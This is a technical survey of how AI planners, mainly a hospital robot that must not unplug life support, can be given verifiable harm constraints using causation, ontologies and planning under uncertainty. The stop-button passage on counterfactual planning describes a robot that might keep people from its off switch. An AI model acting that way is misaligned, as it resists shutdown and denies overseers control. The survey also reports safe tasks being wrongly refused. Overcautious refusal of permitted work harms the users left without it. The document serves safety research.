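ByCut is 0 because the device had already stopped when the power failed. If ByCut stays at 0 and Unplug changes to 0, there is no injury, so the robot caused the injury. The harm is strict because leaving the plug in would have been equally bad. The power cut is not a cause, because it would count as one only if ByRobot were held at 0, and its actual value is 1. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains this restriction to actual values with the same step in a story about two people throwing rocks at a bottle. Beckers and colleagues use deterministic equations, but many planners must handle actions with several possible outcomes. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) develops a definition of causation for nondeterministic models, again with pre-emption as the leading example.

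Richens and colleagues can reach the same answer with a second version of their measure, which counts only the effects along chosen causal paths. If the analyst leaves out the path from the robot to the power cut's effect, the robot counts as having done harm. Beckers and colleagues object that without a rule for choosing paths, the analyst can tailor the result. In reply, Richens and colleagues describe two stories with identical equations. In one, a thief steals $1 from a man, which prevents another thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive they cannot rescue, to spare the captive death by torture. Intuitively, the thief does harm and the shooter does not, so no formula based only on the equations and utilities can get both cases right.

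Beckers and colleagues use condition H3 to handle cases where an action prevents something worse. In their example, an autonomous car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its driver needs 10 seconds to take over. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, though less badly than the crash would have. If its only options were hitting the fence and doing nothing, it harmed the driver but not strictly. The driver replies that he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had warned him. If the model includes warning the driver as an option and he is right about his skill, the harm is strict.

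A ban on strict harm would therefore stop the robot from unplugging the patient but still let the car use the fence. But whether the ban rules out a plan depends on which actions the model lists. An agent that doesn't know of a harmless alternative can prove that its plan does no strict harm, even though a better-informed agent could not.

### Omissions and the choice of baseline

A woman who keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to a friend leaves the friend worse off, but few people would call that harm. Richens and colleagues avoid calling it harm by making "keep the clubs" the default action, and Beckers and colleagues do so by setting the default utility to the friend's utility without the clubs. If the friend has already paid for the clubs, both defaults change and keeping them counts as harm. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a customer who leaves no tip harms a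 waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects one, even though the equations and utilities are the same in both places.

The two groups disagree about whether the baseline should be an action or a level of utility. Each has described cases where the other's choice of baseline gives an odd answer.

| Case | Default action (Richens and colleagues) | Default utility (Beckers and colleagues) |
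|---|---|---|
| A doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction | No harm if the default is the guideline treatment; harm if it is no treatment | Harm |
| Alice keeps her golf clubs, and a thief robs Bob, who could have scared the thief off with a club | Alice did no harm | Alice did harm, because d must be high enough for the robbery to count |
| An officer does not rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy shoots the soldier; if the officer had tried, a different enemy would have fired | The officer did no harm | The officer did harm, because the rescue succeeds if neither enemy fires |
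| A thief takes money from Bob and a colleague replaces it | Harm, along the direct path | No harm if d is what Bob had at the start |

Beckers and colleagues think the doctor's case shows a flaw in using default actions, since the guideline treatment is the obvious default. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a point of comparison, like the control group in a trial, and that the natural comparison here is with no treatment.

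Wrongly blaming the officer or Alice would make a planner too cautious, but missing a real harm can lead it to injure somebody. That favours basing a constraint on actual causation, provided that the constraint also covers intermediate states. Otherwise it would miss temporary harms like the repaid theft.

The choice of baseline also affects whether doing nothing can count as harm. If the default action is to stand still, standing still can never be harmful, because the formula compares it with itself. A robot that ignores an oxygen alarm does harm only if the default is to answer it. Neither definition specifies this default, so engineers have to state and justify it along with their other assumptions.

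Actual causation also takes more computation, because the planner may have to try every alternative action and every set of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether harm occurred is at least as hard as a class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. They expect the models to be small enough for a planner to check all the possibilities. Richens and colleagues reply that even their drug example has a continuous range of doses, which no planner can list. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the same definition of causation but searches only a listed set of suspected causes and a listed set of variables to hold fixed, so it would miss any cause that isn't among the suspects.

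### Why data leave harm undetermined

In the treatment example, the harm can be calculated exactly because the model specifies how many patients are allergic and how many would recover on their own. Engineers rarely know that much. Suppose a very large randomized trial finds that 10% of patients are injured when a nurse moves them to another oxygen supply, compared with 8% when they stay on the device. These rates alone don't determine how many patients the move makes worse off.

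Every patient belongs to one of four groups. Let b be the share who suffer an injury either way, h the share who suffer one only if the nurse moves them, s the share who suffer one only if they stay, and n the share who suffer none either way. The trial gives two equations:

b + h = 0.10

b + s = 0.08

Subtracting the second from the first gives h − s = 0.02. Since s cannot be negative, h is at least 0.02. Since b cannot be negative either, the first equation means that h is at most 0.10. Both limits are possible, as these two populations of 100 patients show:

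| | Injury either way (b) | Only if moved (h) | Only if they stay (s) | No injury (n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least harm | 8 | 2 | 0 | 90 |
| Most harm | 0 | 10 | 8 | 82 |

The trial would give the same results in both populations. A larger trial would not distinguish them, because no patient can both move and stay, but knowing the mechanism would help. If the engineers know that the move never prevents an injury, s is 0 and the harm is exactly 0.02. If a patient's two possible outcomes are statistically independent, the harm is 0.10 × 0.92 = 0.092. A planner could also assign probabilities to rival causal models, but this trial provides no evidence for one population over the other.

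When the true harm is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit on it, which keeps the agent at least as averse to harm as its designers intended. A planner allowed to harm at most 5% of patients would then refuse any action whose upper limit is above 5%, even if the true figure were 2%.

### Inferring what an agent believes about harm

The same limits apply to an outsider trying to infer from an agent's behaviour how much harm it believes it is doing. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the agent maximises expected utility in an internal causal model, and that this model is grounded, meaning that it predicts the effects of each decision with the correct probabilities. They prove that the outsider can then narrow the agent's belief about harm to a range. An agent grounded in the trial above must believe that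 the move harms between 2% and 10% of patients, but nothing it does there reveals where in that range its belief lies. The printed theorem mistakenly uses the probability of a good outcome where the paper's definition of harm requires the probability of a bad one, which would give an impossible range of 82% to 90% for this trial.

The agent's beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer from its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues prove that any behaviour is compatible with the belief that a person would have fared no differently as a member of another group, such as another race or gender.

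These results concern what an agent believes, not how much weight it gives to harm, and agents that behave alike in training may behave differently elsewhere. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and two different internal models fit everything that observers have seen. The AI is then given patients whose blood pressure has been changed by a second drug. For these patients, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time under one model, while the rates are 40% and 80% under the other. Observers therefore can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, observers cannot rule out any decision. A record of good behaviour is therefore not enough for a guarantee, and an engineer who wants one has to examine the agent's model.

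### Checking only what can affect the harm

If engineers do have the model, its structure can save the planner a lot of work. A causal graph has an arrow from X to Y if, for at least one setting of all the other variables, changing X changes Y. For a fixed plan, a variable can affect Injury only if a chain of arrows leads from it to Injury. The planner finds these variables by following the arrows backwards from Injury, and it can ignore the rest.

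Suppose the robot is unsure about 12 yes-or-no facts on the ward, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. For the plan Unplug, Move, only three of these facts have a path to Injury: whether a patient is on the device, whether its battery is charged, and whether it has a backup tank. The planner therefore needs to check only 2³ = 8 cases, each covering 512 combinations that differ only in the other nine facts. The plan causes an injury in one of the eight cases, where a patient is on the device and it has neither a charged battery nor a backup tank, so the planner rejects the plan.

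This works only if the plan is fixed in advance. If the robot runs Look and acts on the result, a dirty camera lens can change which actions it takes. The graph then has to include a path from the lens to Injury through the robot's decision.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) similarly uses graphs to rule out incentives, including an agent's tendency to influence something as a side effect. For agents that make a single decision, Carey's criteria are complete, meaning they rule out every incentive that can be ruled out from the graph alone.

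### What a missing arrow does

The infusion pump from the earlier example draws its power through the trolley. Suppose nobody drew an arrow from "somebody depends on the pump" to Injury, so this is one of the nine facts that the planner ignored. The robot considers a better plan: CallNurse, Unplug, Move. The nurse takes care of the oxygen patient, and the planner finds the plan safe in all eight cases it checks. But in 2,048 of the 4,096 combinations somebody depends on the pump, and the plan injures them. With the arrow, the planner would have four relevant facts and check 16 cases, and the plan would fail in eight.

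Checking all 4,096 combinations in the same model wouldn't help, because the equation for Injury also leaves out the pump. Running the cases in a detailed simulator or on real equipment that included the pump would help. But if the engineers used the faulty graph to choose those cases, they would have no reason to vary the pump and could miss the tests that would expose the error.

Engineers should leave an arrow out only if they have good evidence that there is no effect, because a missing arrow can lead to somebody being injured, while an unnecessary one only adds cases to check. Such evidence is hard to get, because leaving out an arrow means claiming that there is no effect under any setting of the other variables. For example, a robot that unplugged the device a hundred times with a charged battery would never see a patient lose oxygen, and might conclude that the plug doesn't matter.

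Planners that learn their models from experience can make this mistake. *CausGround* (2026) describes a system that builds a causal graph for a robot planner from records of past actions. It keeps the conditions that consistently separate successes from failures and the changes that consistently follow an action, and discards the rest as incidental. This raised the average success rate on simulated household tasks from 24.9% to 53.3%. But task success does not measure safety, and such a filter could discard an injury that follows an action only in rare circumstances.

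### Planning in a deliberately altered model

Engineers can also remove an arrow on purpose. Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning is a design for hypothetical future systems with artificial general intelligence. The agent uses machine learning to build a planning model that is deliberately different from the real world. It finds the best action in that model, then performs it in the real world.

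One use of this technique is in designing a stop button. In an accurate model, pressing the button ends the robot's work and reduces its reward, so the best plan may include keeping people away from the button. If the engineers cut the arrow from the button to the robot's later actions, the button still works in the real world, but the planning model predicts that the robot will carry on whether or not anybody presses it. Guarding the button then doesn't increase the predicted reward. Holtman warns that the technique suppresses strong direct incentives but will not automatically remove all the indirect ones, which can also lead to unsafe behaviour.

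The engineers' altered model is poorly suited to checking for harm because it wrongly assumes that nobody can stop the robot. A robot that plans on this assumption has no reason to avoid situations where stopping is dangerous, such as when it is halfway through lifting a patient. The robot can use the altered model to choose its plan, but the harm check has to use a model in which the stop button works.

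## Giving the planner the concepts that harm depends on

The hospital robot's causal model left out the infusion pump because nobody had drawn an arrow from the pump to a patient's injury. Engineers could add arrows for that pump, the ventilator and the feeding pump, but they would have to think of every device separately. An ontology lets them write one rule for a whole category, such as every machine that keeps a patient alive. A program then works out which objects in the room the rule covers.

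### General rules and particular facts

An ontology of this kind has two parts. The TBox contains general rules and definitions, and the ABox contains facts about particular objects. The hospital robot's TBox might contain these two lines:

InfusionPump ⊑ LifeSupportDevice

CriticalTrolley ≡ Trolley ⊓ ∃powers.(LifeSupportDevice ⊓ ∃supports.Patient)

The first line means that every infusion pump is a life-support device. In the second, ⊓ means "and" and ∃ means "at least one", so a critical trolley is a trolley that powers at least one life-support device supporting at least one patient. The harm constraint is that the robot never unplugs a critical trolley.

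Suppose the ABox contains the facts that trolley T powers P, P is an infusion pump, and P supports a patient, Ada. A program called a reasoner combines these facts with the rules and derives that T is critical, although nobody entered that fact. If the hospital buys ventilators, the engineers add one line to the TBox and the constraint covers them too.

Suppose the ABox contains nothing about who is on the pump. Classical planners treat any missing fact as false (the closed-world assumption), while ontologies treat it as unknown (the open-world assumption).

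| What the ABox contains about pump P | Closed-world conclusion | Open-world conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| P supports Ada | T is critical | T is critical |
| P supports nobody, as a nurse has confirmed | T is not critical | T is not critical |
| Nothing about patients | T is not critical | Unknown |

In the last row, the closed-world robot unplugs the trolley. The open-world robot leaves it plugged in, but only if its rule is "act only when the reasoner proves that the trolley is not critical". If its rule is "act unless the reasoner proves that the trolley is critical", it also unplugs the trolley, because the reasoner has proved nothing either way. The second rule reintroduces the closed-world assumption when the robot decides whether to act. The first rule is safer but requires more work, because an open-world reasoner can't conclude from an empty list that nobody is on the pump, so somebody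 has to record it.

### Checking a language model's plans against an ontology

In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) present VIRF, a system in which a language model plans household tasks for a robot and a reasoner checks the plans. They wrote its ontology in OWL 2 DL, a standard language whose reasoners always finish with an answer. They rejected more expressive rule languages because a safety checker is no use if it might run forever.

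The general rules came mostly from about 40 safety documents. An expert asks a question, such as what the rules are for electrical appliances near water. A search program finds relevant passages, and a language model drafts a formal rule and cites the sentences it is based on. Software matches the draft's terms to those in the ontology and checks whether the new rule contradicts existing ones. The expert then reviews the draft. Three experts handled 124 drafts in two days. They accepted 63 unchanged, edited 29 and rejected 32, which left 92 rules. Some drafts were too broad, covering all liquids when the source concerned only flammable ones, and others described hazards that the source did not mention. This review can catch a bad rule, but it does not prompt the experts to notice a hazard missing from all 40 documents.

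Most rules concern materials and states rather than particular objects. A rule against metal in a running microwave applies to a fork, a pot or a screwdriver if the ABox or another rule identifies the object as metal.

A vision-language model builds the ABox from images in three passes. It lists the objects in the scene, then identifies each one's state and material, then records the relations between them. To check a plan, the system applies each action's effects to a copy of the ABox, runs the reasoner and looks for anything that now belongs to an unsafe class.

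In one example, the planner wants to heat a pot in the microwave. The first six of its seven steps pass. At the seventh, the microwave is on with the pot inside, and a general rule makes every pot metal, so the reasoner classes the microwave as unsafe even though the ABox never gave the pot's material. Each of three verdicts leads to a different next step:

- **Safe:** the robot may run the plan.
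- **Unsafe:** the planner receives a report naming the step, the rule and the facts that triggered it, then writes a new plan or gives up. In a similar soup-heating task, it poured the soup into a glass bowl.
- **Unknown:** the system asks the user, adds the answer to its knowledge and checks again.

If no plan passes within a set number of rounds, the system rejects the task.

However, the paper's detailed procedure for checking a plan returns "safe" whenever the preconditions hold and the reasoner finds no unsafe class, which is the weaker of the two rules in the trolley example. VIRF partly makes up for this by recording some gaps explicitly. For instance, one unsafe class covers a running microwave that contains an object marked "unknown material". This works only if the gap is marked in the ABox and an unsafe class mentions it. Otherwise, the reasoner finds nothing unsafe and the plan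 passes.

Wu and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of faulty scene description. They gave a plate two conflicting materials, marked a spray bottle's contents as unknown, and removed the knife from a scene in which the robot had to slice a tomato. The system responded safely every time. But the missing knife blocked the plan because the robot needed it. If the description had instead omitted a bottle of bleach beside the ammonia, the model would not have included the hazard, and nothing would have blocked the plan.

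### What the 0% result covers

The main test used 210 kitchen tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe instructions for simulated household robots. Wu and colleagues first corrected some of its labels. For example, they marked microwaving a whole potato as unsafe because the potato can explode. All the systems in this table used Gemini 2.5 as the planner.

| System | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Unsafe tasks not rejected | Safe tasks rejected |
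|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 32.7% | 16.5% |
| Planner with all rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 13.3% | 21.4% |
| VIRF, document rules only | 11.0% | 57.8% | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| VIRF, handwritten rules only | 1.0% | 70.4% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| VIRF, rejection without explanation | 0.0% | 63.4% | 15.9% | 33.0% |
| Full VIRF | 0.0% | 77.3% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

The 92 rules drawn from safety documents barely improved safety by themselves. Most of the gain came from 13 common-sense rules that Wu and colleagues wrote by hand. They explain that safety documents seldom state common sense. The document rules also rarely applied in the benchmark. About 45% of its hazards come from simple actions such as throwing or dropping things, and the simulator has no raw meat or children, so rules about contaminated knives or toddlers near blades could not apply.

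Explaining each rejection made the system more useful. Without explanations, the planner abandoned a third of the safe tasks, but its plans contained no more hazardous actions than they did with explanations.

The 12.1% is the share of inherently unsafe tasks for which the system produced a plan instead of refusing. This is compatible with 0% hazardous actions, because a planner can respond to a dangerous instruction with a harmless plan. But the system should have refused these tasks, and when it didn't, safety depended on what the plan happened to contain.

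Zero hazardous plans in 210 tasks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 1.4%, even if all the tasks count as independent trials. In a second experiment with a weaker planner, Qwen-72B, VIRF cut hazardous plans from 11.0% to 1.3%. A check that caught every hazard would have reduced the rate to zero with any planner, so some hazardous plans evidently passed.

All these results also depend on an accurate scene description, which the robot did not have to produce by itself. Wu and colleagues photographed each scene from three to five angles, ran their vision system on every view, merged the results and had an expert correct the remaining errors. In a separate test on 30 scenes, the vision system scored 76.3%, compared with 35.8% for a more conventional object detector.

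The 76.3% is an F1 score, which combines the share of real objects that the system found with the share of its reported objects that were real. A system that found 76 of 100 objects and also reported 24 that didn't exist would score 76%. The score covers only the names of objects, while the safety rules also depend on whether a pan is hot or a bowl is metal. VIRF's hazard rate with its own vision therefore can't be calculated from this score, but it is unlikely to be zero. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if the system overlooked one bottle of chemicals, the checker could miss the danger.

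They also warn that the word "verifiable" may make users overconfident. The check shows only that a plan obeys the rules in the ontology, and a rule that makes sense in a North American kitchen may be wrong elsewhere.

### Connecting the ontology to the planner

VIRF checks plans after the language model has written them. A planner can also consult an ontology while it searches, as John and Koopmann (2023) propose in *Towards Ontology-Mediated Planning with OWL DL Ontologies (Extended Version)*. Their main application is underwater robots, which have to work without contact with an operator. An ontology can define a protected animal as an animal located in a nature reserve. The robot can then infer which fish it must keep further away from, without anyone labelling each fish.

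John and Koopmann keep the planner and the ontology separate, so that experts on each can work in their usual language. Every state has two descriptions, a closed-world list of facts for the planner and an open-world ontology for the reasoner. An interface connects them in three steps:

1. An action changes the planner's list, for example by adding "the robot holds block B".
2. The interface copies the relevant facts into the ontology.
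3. The reasoner answers a fixed set of queries, and the interface adds the positive answers to the planner's list.

If the ontology contains the rule that this type of robot can hold two blocks, and the robot already holds block A, the planner's list now includes "the robot's hands are full". The ontology must also include the fact that A and B are different blocks, because an open-world reasoner does not assume that different names refer to different things. John and Koopmann translate the whole problem into an ordinary planning problem that existing planners can solve. In their first tests, this approach could handle complex problems, though older methods did better in some domains.

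The engineers should phrase every safety query so that a missing answer prevents the action, because the planner receives only positive answers and treats everything else as false. Suppose Unplug requires the answer to "is the trolley critical?" to be false. If nobody knows whether Ada is on the pump, the reasoner can't answer yes, so the planner takes the answer as no and the robot pulls the plug. If Unplug instead requires a yes to "is the trolley certainly idle?", the reasoner still can't answer yes, so the robot leaves the trolley plugged in.

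OntoPlan, which Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) built for household robots, takes the opposite approach to missing facts. A language model turns the user's request into formal goals and constraints, and a classical planner finds the actions, using an ontology that matches the planner's vocabulary term for term. If a user asks the robot to open every door except the one to the home office, the system adds a flag that opening the office door would set, and the plan must leave it unset. A harm constraint could use the same mechanism. On 150 tasks in five buildings, OntoPlan succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 27% for the best alternative.

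Nam and colleagues assume full observability, meaning that the model contains every relevant fact about the scene. In their tests, the facts came from the benchmark's own annotations. Under that assumption, the planner can correctly treat a missing fact as false and needs no third value for unknown facts. A real ward doesn't satisfy the assumption, so their success rate doesn't indicate how the system would behave there.

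### A pedestrian outside the system's categories

All these systems assume that the ontology has a suitable category for whatever the robot meets. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The vehicle had no suitable category for her. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the car's software had done.

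The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", and used the category to predict where each object was heading. It predicted that a vehicle in a lane would normally continue along that lane, and that an object in the "other" category would stay where it was. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever it changed an object's category, it discarded the record of the object's earlier movements.

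| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
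| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moves into the car's path |

The sensors detected her the whole time, but the software never classed her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her category, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before it hit her. At 45 mph, it could have stopped in about 42 metres by braking within the software's own limits, so it would have had time to stop if the software had predicted her path correctly.

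The missing category was only one of several causes. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at a phone as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It also criticised Uber's safety culture. By design, the software waited one second before braking after it detected an emergency, and it would not brake hard if that could only make a crash less severe rather than prevent it.

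The category "other" effectively meant "unknown", and the designers had given it the least cautious prediction available. It would have been safer to assume that an unidentified object could move in any direction at any speed up to some maximum, as Mitsch and colleagues do in their proofs about ground robots. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's movement history when the object's category changes.

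The repeated changes of category were a sign that no category fitted, and a planner can monitor for such changes and slow down when they occur. But other missing concepts don't produce this sign. The hospital robot could correctly and consistently class the infusion pump as "equipment", yet its ontology might have no way to express that a patient depends on it.

### Listing the permitted changes

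One response is to list the changes that the agent may make and discourage all others. *Worrying about the Vase* (TurnTrout, 2018) calls this whitelisting. The agent keeps a probability for each category that an object might belong to. Suppose an action lowers the probability that an object is a vase from 95% to 5%, and the other 90 percentage points move to "broken pottery". Unless that change is on the list, the agent incurs a penalty proportional to the probability that moved. The list can come from videos of acceptable changes. Each permission applies in one direction, so permission to turn ingredients into a cake would not cover the reverse.

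Omissions from a whitelist are less dangerous than omissions from a list of prohibitions, because the agent misses an opportunity rather than possibly doing something engineers forgot to forbid. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with moderate sensor noise, an agent with a whitelist reached its goals without breaking anything, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

As TurnTrout describes it, whitelisting penalizes unlisted changes, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. A planner that needs a guarantee would have to reject any plan containing an unlisted change. The hospital robot would then leave the trolley plugged in even if it had no concept of oxygen, because nobody had listed the change from "plugged in" to "unplugged" as permitted.

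The robot also couldn't clear the corridor. To fix this, the engineers might show it videos of nurses unplugging idle trolleys, which would add unplugging trolleys to its whitelist. But a whitelist can't be more precise than the categories it uses, so if the ontology doesn't distinguish an idle trolley from one that keeps Ada alive, the robot now has permission to unplug both.

TurnTrout states this assumption, along with the assumption that the world divides neatly into objects. Some harm doesn't change any object's category. For example, a strong magnet can erase a hard drive, but the drive is still a hard drive. The agent may also try to prevent people from making unlisted changes, which would be disruptive on a busy ward.

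### When the categories change

An agent that learns may also replace its categories. TurnTrout gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to break up a tiled floor. If it comes to see the floor as a collection of separate tiles, removing one tile no longer counts as breaking anything. The constraint is still there, but it no longer applies to any object in the agent's model.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an early method for carrying a goal across such a change. Let O₀ be the old set of states, O₁ the new set and U a function that scores the old states. The method builds a map φ from O₁ to O₀, then scores a new state by translating it back with φ and applying U. It chooses φ by comparing the structure of the old and new models, so that both make similar predictions about what the agent's sensors will detect.

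The map gives probabilities rather than definite answers. Suppose the old model recorded only whether a patient had oxygen, while the new one records the flow in litres per minute. A low flow might translate to "has oxygen" with probability 0.8. A constraint that was once either true or false then holds with probability 0.8, and the engineers must decide how much certainty to require. A map that fits well overall may also be wrong about the rare states in which somebody dies.

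For some concepts, though, a translation provably exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything that links X₁ and X₂, so that once its value is known, one set gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, exactly when hers can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

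The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Anyone can determine it from either of two distant regions, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region give no further information about the other. Bob's variable must account for everything the regions share, including the temperature, so it must determine the temperature. Alice's variable must be determinable from either X₁ or X₂ alone, because Bob could use either one as his variable, and Alice's must be a function of whichever he uses. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result.

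If Alice is an engineer and Bob is the robot's learned model, the theorem shows which human concepts the engineer can count on finding in the model. "Ada is on oxygen" might qualify if the bedside monitor and the ward's paperwork both reveal it and nothing else connects the two. In practice, both probably also reflect her heart condition, so her being on oxygen does not explain everything they share. An allergy recorded in only one place fails the requirement that both sources reveal it. Even when the theorem applies, it proves only that a translation exists, and somebody still has to find it and confirm that it is the right one.

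### Whether a machine can identify human concepts safely

Could a machine find the translation by itself, from examples that people have labelled? *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification* argues that it cannot do so with a safety guarantee if the examples cover only situations that people already understand. The argument concerns a program that inspects the internal workings of a predictive model and answers a yes-or-no question about each situation, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. The program must meet two requirements:

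- **Safety:** it never answers yes when the true answer is no, although it may answer no when the true answer is yes.
- **Generalisation:** it answers yes in at least one situation outside the easy set, the situations that people can label perfectly.

Because the program's yes answers are always correct, the new ones can serve as further training examples. A second program trained on the larger set must go beyond it again, and so on. If a suitable predictive model is always available, this process can stop only when the answers cover every situation, including ones so strange that people have not decided what their words mean there. How people extend a concept to a new situation depends on what they care about, and the original examples contained no information about that. So the program would somehow have learned about human values without being given that information.

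The argument is not a formal proof, as its authors acknowledge, and they haven't shown that the repeated process ever reaches its end point. One reader pointed out that a program could improve forever by learning at each step to ignore one more blank space at the end of a document, without getting any closer to the hard cases.

A more practical objection is that the program doesn't need to settle strange cases, because it could answer "ambiguous" and the planner could keep to situations where the answer is clear. The paper's counterexample is a pet dog whose robot surgeon turns its whole body into its mirror image. Every organ works, so the dog seems healthy, but it starves because its mirrored biology cannot use any food on Earth. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond. To recognise that mirroring a dog is a case for "ambiguous", the program would have to know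 what matters about dogs.

In the discussion of *Implications of Automated Ontology Identification*, the reader who raised the point about blank spaces also offered a simpler argument that doesn't depend on repeating the process. If two possible worlds have the same labels on all the easy examples, but the correct answer to some new case is yes in one and no in the other, a program that must never wrongly answer yes has to answer no in both. The authors objected that this would make ordinary machine learning impossible, since a set of cat and dog photographs also fits many other distinctions. But ordinary machine learning isn't guaranteed to avoid errors, so the argument threatens only the guarantee of never wrongly answering yes. This argument seems the stronger of the two.

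Under both arguments, people can still study a model and identify its concepts themselves, or add assumptions that rule out one of the two worlds. Suppose the hospital robot learns "safe to unplug" from trolleys that carried only oxygen devices. The labels fit both "no patient is on oxygen" and "no patient depends on anything the trolley powers". When the robot first meets a trolley with an infusion pump, a program that meets the safety requirement must answer that it is not safe to unplug. The trolley then stays plugged in until somebody explains which meaning the engineers intended.

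## Finding a plan that is safe in every possible state

Even with the right concepts, the hospital robot may not know whether a patient is on the device in front of it, so it needs a plan that harms nobody either way. A conformant plan is one fixed sequence of actions that works from every state in the belief state. A contingent plan, like the earlier one that starts with Look, branches on what the agent observes.

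Sometimes a fixed plan is enough. Bolander's father, whose parcel is at one of two post offices, can try to collect it at the first, then at the second, and go home with it whichever office had it. The plan works because asking at the wrong office does no damage, unlike unplugging the wrong trolley.

### The trolley with one unknown and with two

Suppose the robot has only Look, Unplug and Move. Move cannot run while the trolley is plugged in, so any plan that clears the corridor contains Unplug. A fixed plan would run Unplug in both possible states, including the one where a patient is on the device, so no fixed plan can clear the corridor safely. Adding Look doesn't help if the robot does the same thing whatever it sees. A safe alternative is a branching plan in which the robot runs Look, then runs Unplug and Move only if the device is idle. Otherwise it stops and the corridor stays blocked.

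If the robot can also run CallNurse, there is a safe fixed plan: CallNurse, Unplug, Move. A robot that cannot look must therefore call a nurse or refuse the task, but one that can look needs the nurse only when there is a patient.

Now the agent also doesn't know whether the device's backup battery is charged. For the moment, we assume that a charged battery lasts as long as anyone needs it.

| State | Patient on the device | Battery | Result of Unplug |
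|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Charged | The device runs on its battery |
| 2 | Yes | Flat | The patient loses oxygen |
| 3 | No | Charged | No harm |
| 4 | No | Flat | No harm |

The constraint is now that Unplug never runs in state 2. Let the robot have one more action, ReadGauge, which reveals the battery's charge. After every action the planner updates the belief state b in two steps, which Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, define as

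b′ = (all states that the action can lead to from b) ∩ (all states that fit the observation)

The robot starts with the possible states {1, 2, 3, 4}. If Look shows an idle device, {3, 4} remains and the robot can unplug the trolley. If Look shows a patient, {1, 2} remains and the robot reads the gauge. It has to call the nurse only if the battery is flat. The robot could also read the gauge first. If the battery is charged, {1, 3} remains and the robot can unplug the trolley without finding out whether there is a patient.

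Four states form 15 non-empty belief states, and Unplug is safe in the seven that leave out state 2. One of these is {1, 3, 4}, where the robot knows neither fact. The robot might reach this belief state if the engineers are willing to assume that the ward never leaves a patient on a device with a flat battery. A three-valued record would mark both facts "unknown", which leaves state 2 possible, so the robot would have to refuse to unplug the device.

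### Staying safe for ever

Real batteries run down, so an action that is harmless now can leave the robot in a state where harm is only a matter of time. Rintanen, in *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, gives the example of a robot that fetches valuable objects. If it plans only for its current goal, it will climb down for an object into a hole that it can't get out of. The cure is to require that the robot can stay within a set of acceptable states indefinitely. Rintanen's algorithm finds out whether it can:

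1. Start with the set G of all acceptable states.
2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state in G.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.
4. Answer yes if G still contains every possible initial state.

Suppose a patient is on the device and the trolley is d steps from the only socket, with enough charge for c steps. Each step the robot spends moving or waiting uses one unit of charge, but plugging in at the socket refills the battery. A state is acceptable if c is at least 1. If d ranges from 0 to 2 and c from 1 to 3, there are nine acceptable states.

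The first round removes the two states with a charge of 1 at a distance of 1 or 2, because any action there empties the battery. The second round removes the state with a charge of 2 at a distance of 2, because even the best move leads to a state already removed. The third round removes nothing. In the six remaining states, the charge is greater than the distance, and the robot can stay among them forever by always choosing an action that doesn't lead out. The algorithm finds these states without simulating infinitely many steps.

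When the robot can't observe everything, the same algorithm runs on belief states. A belief state is acceptable only if all its states are, but checking each state separately is not enough. Suppose the trolley is one step from each of two sockets, one of them is dead, and the robot doesn't know which. With a charge of 2, it could save the patient if it knew which socket worked. Without knowing, it might try the dead one and use up its charge, so the algorithm removes this belief state. The robot would need a charge of 5 to try one socket, come back and try the other.

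*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves that if the robot can stay safe starting from a belief state, it can also stay safe starting from any subset of it, so learning more never takes away the robot's ability to stay safe.

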